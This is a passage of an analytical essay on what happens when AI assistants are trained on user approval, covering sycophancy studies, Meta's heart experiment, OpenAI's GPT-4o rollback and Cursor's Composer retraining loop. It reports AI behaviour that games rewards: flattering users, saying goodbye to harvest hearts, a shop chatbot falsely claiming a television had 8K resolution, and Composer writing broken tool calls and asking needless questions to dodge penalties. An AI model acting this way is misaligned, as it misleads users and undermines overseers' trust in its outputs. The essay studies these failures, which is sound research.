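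How often programmers kept suggestions matched the time savings better than how often they first accepted them. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama, the models that saved more time, stayed in the code more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly laid out and then delete it, which acceptance counts as favourable but persistence excludes. This gives some support to signals such as the kept edits that Cursor uses in training, although a minute is a short test and three models are too few to establish a correlation.

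### School mathematics

Programmers can usually check their code by running it, but students who practise with an assistant have no comparable way to check what they have learned until they try to work without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied this in high-school mathematics in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, nearly a thousand students took part, and the assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

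One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A second group had GPT Tutor, which gave hints without giving away the answer, and a third practised without AI. All of them then took a test on the topic, without help. The broadcaster KQED reports the scores in *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, and PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes how the students thought they had done. Each figure is relative to the students who practised without AI:

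| Assistant | Practice problems solved | Score on the later test | Students' own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower | Learned as much |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same | Did better |

Both groups overestimated how they compared with students who had no AI. Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where several of the researchers work, notes that even high-achieving students were too optimistic. If the school had asked students whether GPT Base was as good for learning as ordinary practice, they would have wrongly said yes.

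Yet the students' views ranked the two assistants correctly. GPT Tutor users thought it had helped them when it had made no difference, and GPT Base users thought it had made no difference when it had hurt their results. The formula predicts this when b is about the same for both assistants. A school that had already decided to use one of the two could have chosen correctly by asking its students. One experiment with two assistants isn't enough to show that this is common, but it does show that people can misjudge whether an assistant helps at all and still rate the better of two higher.

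H is also positive for the experiment's practice results and negative for its exam results. GPT Base helped students solve the practice problems, so a student who only wanted to finish the homework could honestly press thumbs-up. The same replies harmed a student who wanted to pass the exam, because practice is meant to make students work things out for themselves, and they don't do that when an assistant supplies the answers. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that students tend to use standard AI tools as "an answer machine".

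Students see their practice scores while using the assistant but their exam scores only afterwards. Neither of the practice gains carried over to the exam, so ratings collected during practice would measure help with practice scores, which most schools care little about. Recording the practice scores instead of ratings would have the same problem, even though the scores are objective.

### Personal advice

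People can agree more easily on what a good result is in programming or mathematics than in a quarrel between friends, where the assistant's reply may also change what the user thinks a good result is. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such quarrels, involving 2,405 participants in the United States.

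Researchers first tested how 11 leading models respond to people who describe their own behaviour. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51 per cent of cases on average.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum, without knowing that the forum had ruled against them. They read either a sycophantic reply, which endorsed their actions, or one that agreed with the forum. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone, and the second varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model randomly assigned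 to be sycophantic or not.

The table gives the difference that the sycophantic reply made, in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | Participants | Felt "in the right" | Willing to repair the relationship | Quality of the reply | Likely to use the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
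| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. In each experiment, participants preferred the reply that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. If repair is the result that matters, their ratings ranked the two versions in the wrong order. An A/B test that measured ratings or return visits would have favoured the sycophantic version.

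In this case b clearly differed between the versions, probably because of the replies themselves. If a reply convinces someone that they did nothing wrong, they have no reason to apologise and will think the reply is accurate. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so participants had fewer grounds for doubting them.

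Participants trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they believed that an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much. A reply's rating therefore doesn't reliably show how much it influenced the user or whether that influence was good.

The results in this study are weaker than those in the others because they are mostly what participants said they would do, and nobody checked later who had apologised. The researchers also asked for some written messages to the other person in the dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75 per cent of participants who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read the sycophantic one. Writing a message in an experiment is closer to real behaviour than choosing a number on a scale, but it is much easier than making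 a real apology.

Cheng and colleagues also did not test a neutral version, because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval. They compared endorsement with disapproval, so the difference in ratings could come from pleasure at being endorsed, annoyance at being criticised, or both. A tactful reply that raised the other person's side might have earned better ratings than the critical one while doing as much good.

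Repair is the better result only if the user was at fault. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict provides some independent evidence that the user was, though a Reddit forum has its own norms. In the live chats, the only evidence was the participant's own account. Some participants may have been in the right, and a model that talked them into an apology would not have helped them. The evidence that sycophancy caused harm is therefore stronger for the imagined disputes than for the live chats.

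Each participant saw only one of the two replies, and those with imagined disputes didn't know that outsiders had found against them. Their ratings don't show which reply they would have preferred with that information. This weakens an objection that someone might raise if they think users should judge what helps them, which is that these participants got the reply they wanted.

### Conversations with Claude

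In experiments, researchers control what the assistant does, but participants know they are being studied. Sharma, McCain and colleagues analyzed real Claude conversations, where neither is true. Their comparison of ratings covers more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Because it compares conversations with different ratings on the same product, it comes closer than the experiments to testing the reply claim, although Anthropic released new models during that year.

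A language model sorted the conversations by whether they might distort a user's beliefs, lead the user to leave moral judgements to the assistant, or lead the user to leave personal decisions and actions to it. All three kinds of risky conversation had an above-average share of thumbs-ups. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it doesn't seem to arise just because people rate relationship advice more generously than code.

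The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Those in which a user had taken on a false belief still had an above-average share of thumbs-ups, but the share was well below average for the other two kinds, in which a user had acted on the assistant's judgement or words against their own values.

Users may approve of harmful responses when they can't see the harm and disapprove when they can. A person who believes a conspiracy theory doesn't feel misled, while a person who has sent an AI-written message to a former partner and got a furious answer knows that something has gone wrong. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also interpret the difference this way.

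But the way they detected harm would produce much of this pattern by itself, because they counted harm only when there was evidence of it in the conversation. Signs that a user had acted against their values often included regret, such as "I regretted it instantly", and someone who writes that is unlikely to press thumbs-up. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which is praise. In both cases, the measure of harm partly reflects the user's opinion. The count would leave out users who sent a message and later regretted it without telling Claude, and users who realized a month later that a belief was false.

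The comparison has other limits. The language model misclassified some conversations, including some in which it labelled a user ordering the assistant about as deferring to it. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up might have been for a helpful reply elsewhere in it. People who rate are also an unusual group. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated more careful replies, so the analysis can show that they seldom objected to the risky ones, but not that they preferred them.

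Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out risky replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the best of a growing number of them. The share of risky replies among those selected barely changed as the number grew. The reward model therefore showed little preference for or against such replies, whereas Claude's users appeared to favour them. So the preference for risky replies in the thumbs-up data need not be present in every score that a company builds from human preferences.

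### Sorting tasks by what the user can check

Whether approval agrees with results seems to depend largely on what the user is able to check when giving the rating.

| What the user can check when rating | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The result itself | A message that the other person has answered | Regret goes with few thumbs-ups, though the two measures overlap |
| The result, but not what would have happened without the assistant | Time saved on a familiar project | Developers believed they were faster and were slower |
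| An early result, but not the later one that matters | Homework before an exam | Students overrated both assistants but ranked them correctly |
| Little except the reply | Who was at fault in a quarrel | Participants preferred the reply that made them less willing to repair the relationship |

The first row has the least direct evidence. Some more comes from the suggestions that stayed in programmers' code, and from the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments, who rated the unreliable model much lower than the reliable one when they had learned the right answers. The other three rows don't establish that approval and results usually disagree, because a handful of studies can't show how often this happens, and researchers have more reason to write up a surprising disagreement than an expected match.

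A task's place in the table also depends on how much the user already knows and when they give the rating. A programmer knows an hour after accepting a piece of code whether it runs, and a year later whether it was easy to maintain. Waiting moves a task towards the first row only if the user eventually sees the result and connects it with the assistant. Waiting would not have helped the developers in METR's first trial, because they never saw how long their tasks would have taken without AI. They could have learned this only by doing comparable tasks with and without AI and recording the times, as was done for them in the trial.

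Companies usually put the same thumbs-up button under every reply, so the average share of thumbs-ups combines tasks from all four rows. If half of the ratings concern code and half concern quarrels, a new version that loses 2 points of approval on code and gains 4 on quarrels will show an overall rise of 1 point. The loss on code probably reflects worse help. The gain on quarrels might come from better advice or from more flattery, and there is no way to tell which from the ratings alone. A company that reported approval separately for each kind of task would see the loss on code and would know to doubt the gain on quarrels.

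## What happens when approval becomes the training reward

In most of the studies above, the assistants had not learned from the ratings the researchers collected. In the tax example, training on approval (A) did more harm than good, although approval and helpfulness (H) had been correlated beforehand. A short calculation shows when such training raises or lowers average H.

### A formula for the trained assistant

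Take a single prompt and let A(y) be the share of users who would approve of reply y. The company looks for the policy π with the highest value of

E_π[A] − (1/k) · KL(π, π₀)

This is the training formula from the first section, with approval as the score and 1/k in place of β. The constant k is the training pressure. When k is close to zero, moving away from the original policy π₀ costs so much that the assistant hardly changes, and a larger k makes the move cheaper. The best policy is

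π_k(y) = π₀(y) · exp(k · A(y)) / Z(k)

Z(k) is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(k · A(y)) over all replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. For every policy π,

E_π[A] − (1/k) · KL(π, π₀) = (1/k) · log Z(k) − (1/k) · KL(π, π_k)

The first term on the right is the same for all policies. The second term lowers the total unless π equals π_k, so π_k scores higher than every other policy.

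At k = 3, training multiplies the probability of a reply that 70 per cent of users like, relative to one that 50 per cent like, by 1.8. At k = 10, the factor is 7.4. If the company later retrains from π_k instead of π₀, and users' tastes stay the same, the values of k from the two rounds add.

To see what happens to average H, start with a single reply. The logarithm of π_k(y) is log π₀(y) + k · A(y) − log Z(k), and the derivative of log Z(k) is E_k[A], the average approval under π_k. So

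d log π_k(y) / dk = A(y) − E_k[A]

A reply becomes more common as long as its approval is above the current average. Adding up the effect over all replies gives

dE_k[H] / dk = Σ H(y) · π_k(y) · (A(y) − E_k[A]) = E_k[HA] − E_k[H] · E_k[A] = Cov_k(H, A)

This is the covariance of H and A under the current policy. More training raises average H when the covariance is positive, meaning that the replies users like more also tend to help more, and lowers it when the covariance is negative, meaning that those replies tend to help less. Replacing H with A gives the variance of A, which is never negative, so average approval never falls as the pressure increases, even if average H does.

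Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a matching result for the whole change from π₀ to π_k:

E_k[H] − E₀[H] = Cov₀(H, exp(kA)) / Z(k)

It holds for any trait of a reply that someone can score, and they use it to study agreement with users' false beliefs. They note that real training only approximates π_k, because reward models learn from limited data and a language model can't represent every possible policy.

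The covariance compares replies to the same prompt, whereas a company's logs contain conversations about different things. If easy questions get both more useful answers and more thumbs-ups, approval and helpfulness will be correlated across the logs, even if users prefer a flattering reply over a more useful one for every question. To predict what training will do, a company has to compare several replies to each prompt.

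### An example with four replies

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a user has made a mistake and asks the assistant to check their work. The assistant has four possible replies, and H is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one.

| | H | A | k = 0 | k = 3 | k = 7 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and blunt | 1 | 0.5 | 35% | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| Correct and warm | 1 | 0.7 | 30% | 47% | 51% | 42% |
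| Wrong and flattering | 0 | 0.9 | 5% | 14% | 34% | 51% |
| Wrong and blunt | 0 | 0.1 | 30% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| **Average H** | | | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| **Average A** | | | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| **Covariance of H and A** | | | +0.086 | +0.001 | −0.052 | −0.056 |

Before training, most of the wrong replies are blunt and unpopular. Users approve of 59 per cent of the correct replies and 21 per cent of the wrong ones, so the covariance is positive. Training first removes the blunt wrong replies, which helps users. By k = 3 few of them are left, and most of the remaining wrong replies are flattering ones that users prefer to correct replies. The covariance turns negative just above k = 3, and further training then makes the assistant less helpful. At k = 7 it is only as helpful as it was before training.

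In an A/B test, the k = 7 version's approval would be 27 points higher than the original's, but its helpfulness would be the same. The company could find the best k only by checking whether replies are correct at several levels of training.

These results depend on a reply that the original policy gives 5 per cent of the time. Someone who read ten of the original policy's replies would have a 60 per cent chance of not seeing it. If the original policy never gave it, training on approval would raise H at every k.

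Companies can also select for high scores by having the assistant write several replies and keeping the one that scores highest. In the example, keeping the best of 4 raises average H to 0.81, but keeping the best of 32 lowers it to 0.19, because 32 replies are very likely to include a flattering one. Shapira and colleagues prove that this kind of selection also increases whatever is common among the highest-scoring replies.

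### How often rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested a version of the question of whether the covariance is negative in practice. They took factual questions and added a mistake by the user, who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models then scored all 128.

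On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The researchers then had another model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, the share of selected replies that agreed with the user rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others.

So the same reward made an assistant more truthful on most of these prompts and more sycophantic on a large minority. An average over all prompts could hide the harm. The 30 to 40 per cent figure is only a rough guide to what happens when a company trains on its own users' approval. The replies were written under instructions to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what an assistant would write without them, and the reward models had learned from annotators' comparisons or similar data rather than from users' thumbs-ups.

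### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues did train on users' approval. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to predicted heart reactions, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three learned from a helpfulness score with a weight of 0.7 and a safety score with a weight of 0.3.

Meta then assigned users at random to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

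| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart before, so the 28 per cent rise means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The rise is probably real, but Han and colleagues' significance test treats every prompt as independent. One person may send many prompts and give many hearts, so the test understates the uncertainty. Its range for the smaller rise is 0.7 to 18.7 per cent, and a standard error only about 8 per cent larger would make that rise statistically insignificant. The 28 per cent rise would remain significant unless the standard error were about three times as large.

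The falls of 4 and 16 per cent in the helpfulness score are harder to interpret, because the score comes from a Bradley–Terry model, where only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score would leave the model's predictions unchanged but shrink the larger fall to 2 per cent. It is more informative to express that fall as a difference of 0.25 points. If the scores are accurate, annotators would prefer the original version's reply about 56 times in 100, or about 52 times when it is compared with the version that put a smaller weight on hearts. These losses are modest, and they are in annotators' predicted preferences rather than in H.

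The rise in "bye" is reward hacking, or raising the training score in a way that doesn't serve its purpose. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes said goodbye at every turn, most often when the user's message was unclear. Both versions that learned from hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

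But goodbyes can account for only a small part of the 28 per cent. If a reply with "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, a 2.1-percentage-point rise in the share of these replies would raise the number of hearts by about 2 per cent. The rest must come from other changes, and Han and colleagues found that the most visible was a more cheerful tone. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

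Models trained to sound warmer can make more mistakes. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations, rewrote the assistant's replies to sound warmer while keeping their content, and trained five models on the result. The models' error rate on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The researchers also trained two of the models on cold, direct rewrites of the same conversations, and these stayed about as accurate as before or became more accurate.

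Nobody in that experiment rewarded a false answer. If the same thing happens when a company trains on hearts, accuracy could fall even if no user gave a heart to a false answer. Han and colleagues' reward model would have offered little protection, since it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. But Han and colleagues don't report how accurate their three versions were, so we can't tell whether this happened in the Meta experiment.

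Before the experiment, Han and colleagues used the reward model to predict the rate of hearts for ten earlier versions of the assistant, and the predictions correlated with the actual rates at 0.95. They suggest using the model to block releases that would lower users' satisfaction. But none of those ten versions had learned directly from hearts, so the correlation is weak evidence that the model can predict the rate for versions trained to score well on it.

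### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Its tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally gave good results. A small share of users then tried the new version in an A/B test, which recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use, and they seemed to like it. Some staff who tried the model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it.

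OpenAI trusted the numbers over the testers' doubts and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, the company knew something was wrong. The model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

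OpenAI should have given little weight to the good A/B result. Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings tends to raise the share of thumbs-ups whether it makes the assistant more helpful or less, so a favourable result was likely either way. The staff's doubts were better evidence because they weren't based on the ratings OpenAI had trained on.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The formula above shows how that can happen. If training combines a main score M, with pressure m, and approval, with pressure k, the new policy is proportional to

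π₀(y) · exp(m · M(y) + k · A(y))

In the four-reply example, approval is 20 percentage points higher for the wrong, flattering reply than for the correct, warm one, so the flattering reply gains on the warm one unless its main score is at least 0.2 · k/m lower. A main reward that only slightly favours correct replies can prevent this when k is small, but not when k is large.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the thumbs signal caused the problem. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment", says that each change "may have played a part", and describes the effect of user feedback as likely. It gives no figures for the weight of the thumbs signal, the results of the A/B test, or the amount of sycophancy before and after. Several parts of the model changed at once, and OpenAI doesn't describe a version with every change except the thumbs signal. It would need that comparison to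 isolate the signal's effect, as Meta did by varying only the weight on hearts.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to trying models by hand. It also planned an optional early test for users who want to give feedback. None of the listed changes ends training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still describes these ratings as "often useful", saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This reasoning supports using thumbs-downs more than thumbs-ups, but the taxpayer who dislikes a correct "no" also presses thumbs-down.

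### Where sycophancy comes from

Many researchers trace sycophancy to training on human preferences. Two papers from 2026 question this, and one argues that most of the sycophancy is there before preference training begins.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The models first learned from a large body of text, then from example replies, and then from pairs of better and worse replies. Yang and colleagues tested whether each copy gave up a correct answer when the user objected, whether it sided with the user's stated opinions, and whether it flattered or went easy on people who asked for personal advice.

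That makes nine comparisons, one for each model on each test. In all nine, the copy trained only on text and example replies had a sycophancy score at least 92 per cent as high as that of the copy also trained on preferences. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models were also trained on between 7 and 43 times as many example replies as preference pairs. In each model's training data, the four most sycophantic datasets, by a measure taken from the model's internal activity, were all collections of example replies.

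Tülu 3's agreement with the user on the opinion test rose from 84.8 to 92.0 per cent during preference training, so the earlier stages account for 92 per cent of the final level. That share understates the effect of preference training, because a model that ignored the user's opinion would still agree about half the time. The excess over 50 per cent rose from 34.8 to 42.0 points, and the earlier stages account for 83 per cent of the final excess.

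A more serious problem, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge, is that larger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the example text. A model that learns from these examples may pick up the effects of that training, which would then appear to come from an earlier stage. The preferred replies were also more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones for all three models, so the preference data did push toward sycophancy, as expected.

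At Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at the human choices themselves. They objected that many tests count any agreement as sycophancy, although an assistant ought to agree with a user who is right. A language model therefore judged both how agreeable each reply was and whether the user's claim was valid. The researchers compared how often people chose the more agreeable of two replies with how often they chose the less agreeable one. The table shows the difference in percentage points:

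| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers, asked to judge as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement also came from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human preferences pull only weakly and unevenly towards sycophancy.

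But Chatbot Arena is the dataset most like a thumbs-up button, because its users judge replies to their own prompts. In that dataset, the pull toward sycophancy was strong when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic advice in this kind of conversation. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people who rate replies to their own prompts would produce a more sycophantic reward, because they are likely to believe the mistake in their prompt. The Chatbot Arena figure fits that conjecture, though the datasets differ in many other ways, including the topics and the models that wrote the replies.

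Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a model using language-model judges rather than these human choices. They picked 20 qualities, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. For each quality, they wrote one set of instructions that rewarded it and another that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time when the quality was rewarded and 36.9 per cent when its opposite was. The gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 1.7 at step 500, as one would expect if more training strengthens whatever the reward favours. With 20 qualities picked at random, the gap was positive for some and negative for others.

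The largest effect in their paper required no training. When they placed a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. This gives some support to OpenAI's remark that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

The two papers make it doubtful that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in the models studied. But training on approval can make existing sycophancy worse. In the four-reply example, the original policy already gave the wrong, flattering reply 5 per cent of the time, a tendency that could only have come from the earlier stages. Training on approval raised that to 51 per cent. A company deciding whether to train on thumbs-ups needs to know about that increase, wherever the flattery came from.

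The increase also depends on how sycophantic the model was before preference training. Shapira and colleagues show that, for a trait that a reply either has or lacks, the change is proportional to p · (1 − p), where p is the share of original replies with the trait. A model that sides with the user in 85 per cent of cases has less room to become more sycophantic than one that does so half the time. This may partly explain why preference training added so little sycophancy in some of Yang and colleagues' comparisons. Limited room can't explain why it reduced sycophancy in others, but the formula predicts a reduction when the reward favours correction, as the reward models in Shapira and colleagues' tests did on most prompts.

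None of these experiments trained a model on the approval of its own users and then measured sycophancy. Meta's experiment with hearts came closest, but it measured hearts, predicted helpfulness and safety instead. The size of the effect in a real product is therefore unknown outside the companies.

### Penalising agreement

If a company knows which unhelpful trait its reward favours, it can subtract a penalty for that trait. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. Let m₁ be the average of exp(k · A) over the original replies that agree with the user's mistake, and m₀ the average over the others. The penalty is

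λ = (1/k) · log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that is negative. Among all policies that agree with the mistake no more often than the original did, the resulting policy is the closest to the one that the company would have got without the penalty.

In the four-reply example at k = 10, λ is 0.30. Subtracting it from the approval score of the wrong and flattering reply keeps that reply at 5 per cent. Average H is then 0.95 instead of 0.48, and average approval is 0.68 instead of 0.79. The company loses some approval but gets a far more helpful assistant, because the rest of the approval signal still penalises blunt mistakes.

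The calculation assumes that the company can recognise a flattering reply. A real detector has to decide whether the user is wrong and whether the reply agrees with them, sometimes from a hint or an omission. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector can teach the model to exploit its errors. They derived the penalty mathematically and did not test it on a model. The penalty also covers only the trait someone thought to penalise, so it would not have stopped the goodbyes at Meta.

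### Ratings in hindsight

A more general remedy is to change what raters know. The analysis so far has treated A(y) as a fixed property of each reply, but training can also make a model better at misleading its raters. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that human evaluators were more likely to accept a model's wrong answers after it had trained on human feedback. *RLHS* cites this work as evidence of reward hacking.

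An immediate rating is largely a forecast of how the advice will turn out, and *RLHS* points out that the advice itself influences that forecast. An assistant can therefore get a better rating either by leading the user to a better decision or by making the user too optimistic. If the rater sees the outcome first, false optimism no longer raises the rating.

The researchers tried this in an artificial shop. A user wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had three products to choose from. The chatbot could see all the features, but the user had to ask about them. The user's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

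A large language model played the users and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 comparisons for training. For one set of chatbots, it judged each conversation as soon as the user had decided. For another, it was first told whether the purchase met the user's requirement. Training on immediate judgements steadily raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. With hindsight judgements, satisfaction and utility rose together. The same pattern held for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses.

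They then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service once after deciding and again after learning the outcome:

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

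An A/B test using the immediate ratings would have found no meaningful difference between the two chatbots, even though one left people worse off than if they had bought nothing and the other clearly helped them. The reply claim also seems to have failed for the chatbot that left people worse off, since immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility only for the chatbot trained in hindsight.

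These results show that the timing of ratings can matter a great deal, but hindsight was unusually easy to simulate in the shop. Each user had one requirement, which the simulation could check against a list of features. People in the final test also chose from a few set questions and read answers the chatbots had written in advance. In a dispute between friends, a simulator would have to predict how the other person would react, and it might be wrong.

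*RLHS* argues that errors in the simulator give the assistant no incentive to mislead anyone, because the simulator doesn't take the assistant's claims as input. This holds for claims about a product, but the assistant still influences what the user does next. For example, if the simulator overestimates how well confronting a friend turns out, training could teach the assistant to recommend confrontation.

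Hindsight also didn't show users everything they had missed. In the test with people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so someone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase would not have learned that it was good.

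## What repeated retraining does to the assistant and its users

A company that has trained an assistant on approval can release it, collect ratings of its new replies and train it again. This creates a feedback loop, in which the assistant's replies shape the ratings it learns from next. The formula for a single round of training treated users' tastes as fixed, but over many rounds users may change what they ask for, stop using the product, or come to like different replies.

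### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor ran such a loop in 2026 with Composer, its coding model. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, each cycle starts with billions of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts users' responses into rewards and uses them to update the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It then runs coding tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

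Cursor trains on real sessions because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Federico Cassano, a Cursor researcher, also says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks there. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the user responses Cursor trains on are to the version it is about to update. Responses to older versions would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still raises the reward.

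In the A/B test, more of the retrained model's edits persisted and users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, but its replies also arrived 10.3 per cent faster. The speed may have pleased users regardless of the quality of the code.

Jackson and colleagues also found two faults that training had introduced. One involved tool calls, the commands Composer writes to read files and run programs. Cursor discarded training examples that contained a call in an invalid format, and Composer began writing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues call this deliberate, but training can produce it without the model planning it. Each failed attempt at a hard task made further attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, other replies had to become more likely, and training never penalized broken calls. Cursor fixed the fault by treating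 broken calls as failures.

Composer also began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward never penalised asking too many, so the model edited code less and less often. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Needless questions could even improve an approval measure. Suppose a model makes 80 routine edits, of which users keep 72, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 10. Users keep 82 per cent overall. If the model replaces every risky edit with a question, users keep 72 out of 80, or 90 per cent, although they now have 10 fewer useful edits. Cursor's A/B results don't include the number of edits, so some of the rise in persistence may have come about in this way.

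### Which faults users expose

These two examples only partly support Jackson and colleagues' argument that real users turn each attempt at reward hacking into a bug report. Users probably noticed both faults, since a broken tool call gets nothing done and a needless question wastes time. But Cursor was discarding the evidence about broken calls, and its reward didn't penalize needless questions. Cursor discovered the excess questions by separately tracking how often the model edited code. A company may therefore need measurements besides the reward to find a fault, even one that users notice.

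The argument fails for faults that users don't notice in time. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit. If a security hole in an edit comes to light after 30 days, Cursor could have released 144 versions by then, and users' approval of the faulty code would have counted as a success in training. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as assistants take on longer tasks, because users will judge finished work. This should expose more faults, but a security hole can be just as hard to see in finished work.

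People may be even less likely to notice faults in advice. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a paper on chatbots for mental health, cites research in which people were much worse at recognising an AI's bias when it favoured their own views. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers running on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Training on those ratings would have provided no signal that the advice was faulty.

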